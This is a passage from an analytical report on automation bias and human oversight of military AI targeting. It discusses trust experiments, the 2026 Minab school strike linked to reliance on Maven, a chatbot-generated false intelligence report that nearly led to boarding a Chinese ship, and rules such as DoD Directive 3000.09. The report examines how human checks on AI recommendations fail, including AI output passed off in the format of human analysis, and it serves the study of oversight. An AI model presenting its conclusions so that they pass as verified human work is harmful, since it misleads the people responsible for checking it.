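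The gap closed when people got more detail, but for the same reason, this may not be an improvement. It is one if people used the detail to judge each target. The abstract supports that reading, since it reports "more thoughtful evaluations" when the system explained itself. But if an explanation makes a wrong recommendation more persuasive, the gap closes because people approve more bad strikes.

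The experiment can be reconciled with the account of the Israeli officer who told Abraham about spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, because an officer who is wary of the software may still be under orders to approve its list quickly. Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute errors to the organisation, rather than to the operator's bias, when an army's procedures call for staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

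Surveys of what people say about AI also tend to find caution. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes an experiment in which American officers rated how far they would trust various AI-enhanced weapons. The officers questioned the merits of teaming with machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on a military dilemma, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody who got advice from the robot mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own. But someone swayed by the advice might well say the same, so such statements are weaker evidence than a count of what people did.

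### Seeing for oneself or relying on memory

Two experiments with nearly opposite results show how much depends on whether people can check the AI's advice. The first, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, had 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy operate a simulated remote gun in August and September 2024. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger carrying, for example, a rifle or only a camera appeared near their colleagues. The cadets could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed this only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of image-recognition software, and the labels could be right or wrong.

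Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions. The task was hard enough that correct labels could have prevented some mistakes. In one set of clips, cadets made the wrong decision much more often when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, which means they shot people who posed no threat.

Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that labels might be wrong, so some of them may have decided to ignore the labels. The cadets could also see the stranger for themselves, and people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool. The experiment cannot separate these two plausible explanations. With only 81 participants, it could also have missed a modest effect. It is good evidence that labels don't automatically override a soldier's judgement, but it cannot show that they have no influence.

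In the second experiment, people could check the advice only against their own memory. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 American students in a laboratory and 423 adults online. Each participant made 12 decisions as the operator of an armed drone. For each, they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds apiece, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot said whether it agreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but not that it would agree or disagree at random.

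| | Students | Online adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept it when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed it when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online group's final answers were less accurate than random guessing. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 68 per cent of their answers when a humanlike robot disagreed, and 65 per cent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. Those who kept their first answer had been more confident in it than those who changed it. In both groups, people were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so it was harder to persuade them to attack than to call off an attack.

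Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. The robot certainly had far more influence than it deserved, but the participants had no way to discover that. Consider someone who is right 72 per cent of the time and believes that the robot is right 90 per cent of the time. When the two disagree, that person should side with the robot every time. If they make their mistakes independently, they will disagree in about a third of cases:

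0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90 = 0.324

That is about four disagreements in 12 decisions. The robot disagreed six times, a difference few people would find suspicious. The researchers never told participants which answers had been right. The participants' main mistake was to assume that the robot was good at the task, and the online group rated it as better than themselves. No one received advice from a human partner, so the experiment can't show whether people defer more to a machine than to a person who sounds equally sure.

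### Why the results differ

The rates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Holbrook and colleagues divided the number of reversals by the number of times the robot disagreed with the person. The rates of 3.9 per cent for cadets and 9.0 per cent for civilians also count trials in which the AI agreed. If first answers in that test were as accurate as those in practice, wrong advice contradicted a correct answer in about 199 of the cadets' trials and 414 of the civilians'. The cadets gave way in about 10 per cent of these trials and the civilians in about 35 per cent. These rates are easier to compare with Holbrook's 58 and 67 per cent, although Holbrook's figures also include switches from a wrong answer to a right one.

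The remaining difference fits how much evidence people had to check the advice against. The Australian cadets could watch the stranger throughout, and the labels hardly affected them. The West Point cadets had a picture and a guide to the aircraft's features, and wrong advice sometimes misled them. The drone operators had only a memory of something they had seen for less than a second, and most of them deferred to the advice. The experiments differed in many other respects, so this pattern is weak evidence by itself. But a similar pattern appears within two of the experiments. In the aircraft test, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and in the drone experiment, the least certain operators deferred most.

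Armed forces use AI targeting software mostly where people can't easily check its answers, for instance to find patterns in the phone records of thousands of people. An analyst who reviews a name on a list is much like Holbrook's volunteers, with a score from the software and little direct knowledge of the person. An analyst looking at a clear picture of a truck is closer to the Australian cadets. The same analyst might trust the software too much when reviewing names and too little when looking at pictures.

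High stakes do not seem to make people distrust AI in every situation. The Israeli personnel grew warier as the expected collateral damage rose, but most of Holbrook and colleagues' volunteers deferred to the robot even after seeing pictures of children and of the destruction after a drone strike. One possible explanation is that people were wary of killing, whoever suggested it. For the Israeli personnel, distrusting the software meant refusing a strike, so caution about AI and caution about killing led to the same decision. The volunteers had no safe choice, because their instructions said that enemies they spared would go on to kill civilians.

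The danger of holding fire may also explain the Australian cadets' mistakes. They were protecting colleagues on the screen, who could have been killed if the cadets did not shoot a real gunman. They erred towards shooting, with or without labels. The Patriot crew that destroyed the Tornado were under stronger pressure, because they believed the missile was coming for them. An operator who expects to die if they ignore a true warning has good reason to act even on one that is probably false, and a survey on approving air strikes does not test that.

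Time pressure alone doesn't explain why people deferred to the AI. The drone operators had unlimited time to study the final picture, yet they deferred more than people who had only 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft. Extra time helps little when the picture no longer shows the answer. Time should matter more when there is evidence to check, but the aircraft test's shorter rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the test can't show which change made people change more answers.

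### Conditions no experiment has reproduced

As in the older laboratory studies, the advice was wrong far more often than a useful military system's would be. The algorithm in the aircraft test and the robot in the drone test were right only about half the time. Participants also made only ten or twelve decisions, which is too few for people to grow complacent.

A more realistic test, using software that errs once in a hundred times, would be laborious but possible. The West Point cadets faced about 258 wrong recommendations in total, and researchers would need about 25,800 decisions to observe as many. At 20 seconds each, these would take 143 hours, or about 36 minutes for each of 236 cadets. However, each cadet would meet only about one error, and half an hour would still be a poor substitute for months of service in which the software has hardly ever been wrong.

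None of these experiments imposed a real penalty for rejecting the AI's advice. Participants who rejected a target did not have to justify it in writing or explain the delay to a superior, and they did not fall behind a quota. Nobody lost a colleague by doubting a true warning. Researchers cannot ethically reproduce some of these penalties, but they could easily require a written reason for each rejection or have an officer ask for more targets. The Israeli replica would be a good place to try this, because it would show whether people who are wary of the software stay wary when a commander wants a faster pace.

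The volunteers in these tests made one decision at a time, whereas an air-defence crew has to follow several tracks, listen to the radio and answer to headquarters. The volunteers were also rested. The West Point cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, and nobody had been awake all night or reviewing targets for weeks.

Finally, the volunteers gave their answers alone. In a real targeting cell, an analyst confirms a label, a lawyer sees that an analyst has confirmed it, and a commander sees that both have approved. Even if each of them would reject most wrong advice alone, they might not do so after a colleague has accepted it. The cadets' 8.3 per cent therefore doesn't show how often a wrong label would get past two reviewers. The rate would be 0.7 per cent if the two judged independently, but still 8.3 per cent if the second relied entirely on the first.

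## The 2026 Iran war: the Minab school strike and the Chinese ship

A second reviewer adds protection only if they can see something the first one missed. The US military depended on such reviews for thousands of targets after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with help from Maven Smart System, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). One of the first day's targets was a girls' primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and nobody discovered the mistake in time. That spring, a false intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with a chatbot almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Officials discovered the mistake after military aircraft had taken off.

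In this war, Maven brought data together in one display. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed ways to attack it, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Almost every American strike involved Maven in some way, but in many of them it may only have helped plan an attack on a target that people had chosen long before.

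### A school beside a naval base

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School on the first morning of the war, as parents were hurrying there to take their children home. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reported two missiles. The Associated Press (2026), which reconstructed the attack from video footage, human rights reports and interviews, reported at least one.

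Published death tolls range from just over 150 to about 180. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children, and a United Nations fact-finding mission also counted at least 156, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026). Early counts were higher: Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165 in March, when Iranian state media were already reporting at least 175. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180 in May. In July, US senators cited 175 in a letter to the Pentagon, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), although Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, gave 168. The number of children is more certain because Airwars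 recorded the names and ages of the dead. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts it at more than 100.

The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and US databases still listed the school's site as one of the Guards' facilities. But commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 builders had finished the walls and separate entrances that cut the school off from the base. Torpey reports that an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so it could be found without secret intelligence.

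News reports often blame the age of the American data. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, *The New York Times* reported that the imagery was seven years old. But an image from about 2019 should already have shown the walls and the playground. Either the Americans were using older data, or somebody looked at a picture of a school and did not recognise it. More recent images would have fixed the outdated data, but would not necessarily have helped somebody recognise the school.

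One analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system. The Decoder credits the story of the note to the Los Angeles Times and Torpey credits it to Bloomberg, but they should count as one source because both seem to rest on the same reporting: the agency in charge of the database sent its reply to Bloomberg.

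A separate account suggests that the warning was more explicit. According to a New York Times report cited in Reader Supported News' *Four Months After the Horrific Iran School Bombing, Fears Grow*, at least one analyst told a colleague several years ago that the United States appeared to be targeting what was now a school. Military officials nevertheless kept revalidating the site as a target. Each review should have been a chance to find the mistake, but a reviewer who checked only the database would have found a complete record with several earlier approvals. Those approvals may have made the record look more trustworthy.

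### Unheeded warnings and missing staff

Commanders also had reason to suspect the target list as a whole. Three people told CNN that officials had received repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that senior officers ignored the warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Even without knowing which of a thousand records was wrong, staff could have checked the oldest ones first, or those for buildings in towns.

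US doctrine includes an optional procedure called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but nobody has established whether Central Command, which ran the war, used it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017. If he is right, the shortage of competent reviewers began long before the war.

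The Pentagon had also cut the staff who specialise in preventing civilian deaths. Their number across the department fell by about 90 per cent in recent years, to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. According to Torpey, none of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the launch. On the day itself, even the full team of ten, working for ten hours, would have had only six minutes for each of 1,000 targets. They could have done much more in the preceding months, for example by comparing the target list with public lists of schools and hospitals.

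### Two accounts of AI's role

In the first weeks, unnamed officials mostly ruled AI out. Some told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably reflected a common human error. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a target and passed this on to Central Command, according to Gizmodo's summary of the same reporting. Other early sources disagreed about what the building was supposed to be. One told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was listed as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the area.

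*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) made the fullest case against blaming AI, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound would have been a "deliberate target", which analysts select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. Central Command has built up a list of such targets over decades, and military lawyers review it. People check the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can request computer-vision software that detects small changes between satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. Albergotti argues that people made an error AI would have been unlikely to make, and that a simple internet search could have prevented the strike.

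Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry gave Bloomberg a different account, which Torpey summarises. They blamed bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much reliance on Maven. The Minab site was entered into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some people at Central Command expected the software to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why. O'Connor's Newsweek article also lists overreliance on AI among the reported causes, but it draws on earlier news reports and so does not independently confirm Bloomberg's account.

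Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. But after the strike Palantir added functions that check for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. Some users had assumed that the software already did this. The company was evidently able to build such a check, but that doesn't show that it had promised one.

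The accounts from March and September are largely compatible, because Albergotti's sources were explaining where the error came from and Bloomberg's were explaining why nobody caught it. People created the stale record, and others may then have trusted Maven to notice that it was stale. Where the accounts conflict, Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know, since Albergotti's mostly described how such reviews normally work and had to guess what had happened to this target. However, officials at a command under investigation have an interest in sharing the blame with a contractor, just as Palantir has an interest in blaming the data.

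Bloomberg's sources describe an omission error. The crew of the Gettysburg made a similar mistake when they trusted their equipment to mark friendly jets. That equipment was broken, whereas Maven may have worked as Palantir intended. A user who waits for a warning that the software cannot give has misunderstood the software, and a short briefing might have corrected that.

It is harder to tell how much this misunderstanding contributed to the deaths. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021. The 2015 strike happened before Project Maven existed. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths "often came from false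 assumptions that go unchallenged". Lewis argued that AI can speed up this type of error if it only copies the way people already work.

The role of Claude, the Anthropic language model connected to Maven, is even less clear. The Decoder writes that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times reported that Claude helps identify points of interest and does not directly create targets, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing targets. The school's site had been in US databases for years, so software did not need to discover it. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive has said he doesn't know whether or how the military used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

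Humans may well have made the final decision at Minab, as Admiral Cooper promised they always would. None of these accounts suggests that Maven launched a missile by itself.

### An inquiry with no published findings

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. Cooper said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to keep the report closed until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026). O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released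 any findings.

Everything publicly known about the Minab inquiry comes from unnamed officials, so outsiders can't check whether "overreliance" is a formal conclusion, how many people it applied to, or what evidence supports it. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked in March what part Maven had played, and the Pentagon has declined to answer while the investigation continues. The inquiry into the Vincennes published Aegis recordings that contradicted the crew's memories. Maven might hold comparable records of who opened the Minab file and for how long, but nobody has released any.

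The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had also delayed the standard intelligence review of the strike. Libertarian Institute's *CENTCOM ‘Locked Down’ Investigation Into Strikes on Iranian School* (2026) adds that the military had completed only the part that checks whether a weapon hit and destroyed its intended target. By that measure, the strike on the school succeeded, as did the strike on the farmer's truck in the invented case. Officials involved in the unreleased inquiry told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. President Trump nevertheless said in March that he thought Iran had done it.

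The UN mission published its conclusions in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and acted recklessly. Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued in March that the strike was more than a blameless mistake. These judgements concern what the United States should have done, and they don't depend on whether anyone trusted Maven too much. If an officer relied on software to check a target when a current photograph would have shown a school, that would explain the error but not necessarily excuse it legally.

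### What a second check can catch

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets on a list are wrong. The figure is invented, because nobody has published an error rate for the strikes on Iran. A second reviewer with independent evidence, such as recent images and local maps, catches 80 per cent of the errors:

20 × (1 − 0.80) = 4 wrong targets left

Another reviewer sees only the stale record that produced the errors, and catches 10 per cent:

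20 × (1 − 0.10) = 18 wrong targets left

The reviewer with the stale record may be just as careful. They can spot a mistyped coordinate or a missing signature, but may see nothing wrong with a record that lists a school as a naval facility. Each further reviewer in the table catches the same share of the remaining errors.

| Reviewers | Each sees the same stale record | Each has independent evidence |
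| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 wrong targets | 20 wrong targets |
| One | 18 | 4 |
| Two | 16 | Fewer than 1 |
| Fifteen | 4 | Almost none |

It takes about fifteen reviewers with the stale record to match one who has independent evidence. That estimate is too low because it assumes that each reviewer finds something the others overlooked, and people who read the same file tend to miss the same things. If the first reviewer finds every error detectable from the record, the other fourteen add nothing and 18 wrong targets remain.

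Whether a check is independent depends on where its evidence comes from, so using a different person, office or program doesn't guarantee independence. A language model that summarises an old database will repeat the database's mistakes, and a website that copied its map from the same database wouldn't help either. For the Minab site, the 2019 note, the newer satellite images and the school's own web page all offered independent evidence.

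A second check would also delay about 20 lawful strikes if the independent reviewer wrongly rejected 2 per cent of the 980 correct targets. The delay can be dangerous if the target is a missile launcher that may fire or drive away, but it matters much less for a building that has stood in the same place for years.

Checking the targets would have taken little work. At five minutes per target to look at a recent image and search a public map, 1,000 targets would take 83 hours. Nine analysts could finish that in a ten-hour day. They would have had a good chance of noticing a football pitch and a playground, though they would not have established what happens inside every building.

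### Why 1,000 strikes a day doesn't reveal the review time

Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives an average of 86 seconds between one target and the next. This doesn't measure how long people spent checking each target. The two figures would be equal if a single team had reviewed every target, one after another, during those 24 hours.

Fifty teams working in parallel would each have had 20 targets, and could have spent 72 minutes on each without slowing the strikes. Reviewers could also have started earlier. The attackers chose when the war began, and analysts had compiled much of the target list over many years, so a target struck on 28 February might have had a thorough review in January.

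The number of strikes doesn't prove that the reviews were careful either. A building can stay on a list for ten years even if people spend only ten seconds on its file each time they renew its approval. Finding a school on the list depends on how long people spend reading the file, not on how long the file has been in the system.

Testimony is better evidence of review time than an average calculated by division, although it is still vague. Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the opening attack had reduced the time for additional confirmations, and that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking as an outside expert about such systems in general, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review targets. Neither he nor Bloomberg's sources gave a review time for the Minab file. To find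 it, investigators would need to know who opened the file, when, which images they looked at and how many other targets they handled that day.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military, warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

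An analyst at Special Operations Command had given an AI chatbot intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

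That second use may have done as much harm as the first. People who read a chatbot's answer on a screen know where it came from, but those who received the report saw a familiar format and apparently took it for conventional analysis. Israeli personnel in the experiment by Shereshevsky and colleagues were wary of software, but that wariness offers no protection if the software's conclusion looks like an officer's work.

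The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft had already taken off, and two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's error and called off the operation. They found the error shortly before the planned interception, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

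Human oversight worked in this case, though very late, because the officials checked the evidence behind the report. Rereading the report alone would have given them little reason to doubt it, since its format was polished. But as with Petrov's false alarm, one success is weak evidence of how often such checks work. Forces may also examine a plan to board a Chinese ship more closely than a routine one, and nobody has counted the false reports that led to less dramatic decisions.

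In the opinion of one source who spoke to CNN, the report "almost started a war". The Americans were preparing to board the ship, not sink it. A search might have ended with an apology, or with a fight if the crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby. The incident resembles the danger that Scharre described, in which a machine's error creates a crisis that no leader wanted, but there were still several people and a good deal of time between the error and any shooting.

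CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. It also did not say where the ship was going, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), although Torpey describes the supposed components as bound for Iran. The published accounts don't identify the chatbot, the person who first doubted the report or the officer who ordered the preparations. They also don't explain why the chatbot was wrong. It might have invented a detail, misread an ambiguous manifest entry or drawn a bad inference from accurate data, and each error would need a different correction. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions.

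### Bad data, trust, haste and command decisions

The two cases are easy to file together as examples of trusting AI too much. Separating the possible causes shows how different they were.

| Possible cause | Minab school | Chinese ship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad data | A record years out of date | None reported in the original intelligence |
| Automation bias | Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale records | The analyst accepted and passed on the chatbot's conclusion |
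| Haste | More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Aircraft took off before officials had examined the evidence |
| Command decisions | Ignored warnings, few civilian-harm staff, a very large first attack | No single standard for verifying AI-generated information |
| Check against other evidence | Available but apparently not made | Made shortly before the operation |

The error began with an outdated database record, though overreliance on Maven probably removed one of the last chances to save the school. Military experts told Albergotti that reviewers would have taken the building in Minab off the target list if the database had listed it as a school. Trust in Maven would then not have mattered. If nobody had trusted Maven, the record would still have been wrong, and staff would have caught the mistake only if they had used the time to look at other evidence. Officials had reviewed the site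 several times before without correcting the record.

In the ship case, the false claim seems to have started with the chatbot. If the analyst had compared its answer with the manifest, there might have been no report, aircraft or boarding party. The ship is therefore a clearer case of automation bias than Minab, although Minab has become the better-known warning about military AI. This conclusion is provisional, because CNN's account doesn't show whether the analyst trusted the chatbot and skipped the check, lacked the knowledge to make it, or made it and was still misled. Automation bias is a weaker explanation for the actions of the officers who relied on the report, because they were trusting a colleague if they didn't know a chatbot had produced it.

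Time pressure also differed between the two cases. A boarding takes time to arrange, and somebody used that time to examine the evidence. Any useful check of the school had to happen before the missiles were launched, and because the building was fixed, staff had years to make one. Commanders had military reasons to attack many sites at once, since surprise works only on the first day. Those reasons are strong for an air-defence radar that could shoot down a pilot. They are weaker for a supposed factory or depot, where staff could have delayed the strike until they had looked at a new photograph.

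The commanders' responsibility is easier to establish for the Minab strike than for the ship. If the reports are accurate, senior officers had been told repeatedly that the intelligence was old, and the Pentagon had cut the teams responsible for protecting civilians. A Maven operator had no control over either of these things. In the ship case, CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems with different safety procedures. It is not known whether the analyst broke a rule about checking a chatbot's work or had no such rule.

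## Rules and safeguards for human oversight (2012 to 2026)

The Pentagon has had a rule for autonomous weapons since November 2012. The second version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any type of weapon, set a minimum time for a decision, or require a person to approve each attack. It is unclear whether any rule covered the analyst's chatbot.

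### Appropriate levels of human judgment

According to the Congressional Research Service, US officials treat "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right amount of human involvement differs between weapons. A sailor who had to approve every shot at twenty incoming missiles would be too late for most of them, so an officer has to exercise judgement earlier, when deciding whether to switch the system on. But violations of such a flexible standard are hard to prove, because an officer who gives a supervisor eight seconds to veto an attack can also call that appropriate.

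Other parts of the directive are more definite. Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Operators must be able to see the system's status and have clear procedures for switching functions off. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those the officials approved.

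Some weapons need no senior review, including those defending bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision. A Patriot battery in automatic mode guarding a base against missiles appears to qualify, although a Patriot in that mode killed Lieutenant White in 2003. The exemption is understandable, since armed forces have used such defences for decades, but it means that a weapon can be exempt because it has long been in use, even if its record is poor.

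The directive is meant to make "unintended engagements" less likely. The 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined these as force that damages people or objects "that human operators did not intend to be the targets". The Minab strike fits this definition poorly, because planners intended to hit that building but were wrong about what it was.

The 2023 revision of the directive changed little. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office and also co-wrote the aircraft-recognition experiments, called it "not a major policy change". A larger change may follow from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which President Trump on 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision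 cycle.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, because *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the existing reviews as current on 23 September. In his memorandum, Trump calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that people can monitor and correct. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the risks of a rushed rewrite. He worried about friendly fire and about an enemy tricking a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians so that the ally would expel American forces from its bases.

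GAO (2026) found that large staff cuts in 2025 had left the Pentagon's main testing office overloaded and without enough expertise for some programmes. Wood and Hamilton note that models in the field benefit from retraining on fresh data, but testing one version can take longer than building the next. Even a small change in the data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to work out. They suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms so that review runs alongside development. That could catch faults while they are still cheap to fix. But the firms could decide when to consult these advisers, so someone else would still need the power to refuse the weapon.

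### Software that isn't a weapon

The directive applies only to weapons. Maven only recommends targets, so it seems to fall outside the directive, however many strikes it supports. This is a serious gap, because the overseer's hardest work now often happens before anyone chooses a weapon. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system.

The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development and recommendations to attack, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. The Senate committee's version would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. It would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without such judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's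 AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the Senate bill doesn't describe what this judgement would look like. The bill's requirement to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress may prove more useful, because outsiders currently have almost no figures on them.

The United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and dozens of countries have endorsed it. The declaration covers military AI, including decision-support systems. Endorsing countries agree to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. They also agree to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and nobody inspects whether countries comply.

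### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. They use it to demand that human involvement in an attack be informed and effective, not merely formal. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) argues that the exact term matters less than an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack such control.

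Governments have discussed human oversight of AI weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its group of experts has been drafting possible rules. The December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), includes measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

The clause shows that diplomats recognise the problem, but a government could comply with it by giving a one-hour lecture. It also applies to autonomous weapons, whereas most of the evidence on automation bias comes from people who review a machine's recommendations. Article 36 (2025) adds that negotiators should not confuse automation bias with bias in data. Engineers may be able to correct a model that wrongly flags men from one district because of its training data, but if analysts approve whatever the model flags, the human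 decision becomes "nominal" and commanders have to change how the analysts work.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep other demanding provisions that were in the draft by July 2026. One would ban autonomous weapons if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires. Others would require human judgement and control, and testing in realistic and variable conditions.

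The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank's use seldom changes, but a bus that may be a lawful target while carrying soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the afternoon. The restriction would reduce how much target assessment a weapon must perform after launch. Earlier drafts included it, but negotiators removed it.

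### Two more years of talks

Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules when the members met in Geneva in November 2026, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). ThePrint reported in March that the United States and Russia consider the existing law of war sufficient. That law already forbids attacks on civilians, so a drone attack on a market can be condemned without a new treaty. Supporters of new rules reply that existing law places duties on people and states, and that it may be unclear whose duty was broken when a machine chose the target.

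In a 2022 paper, China supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that few armed forces would want. Among other conditions, the weapon had to be impossible to stop once launched.

Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. They did not get them because the convention works by consensus, which lets any member block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that on 21 November the members instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The members left open whether the accord would be binding. Some observers want a treaty process outside the convention. Willing countries could then write stricter rules, but probably without the countries that build the most advanced weapons.

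### Blame without control

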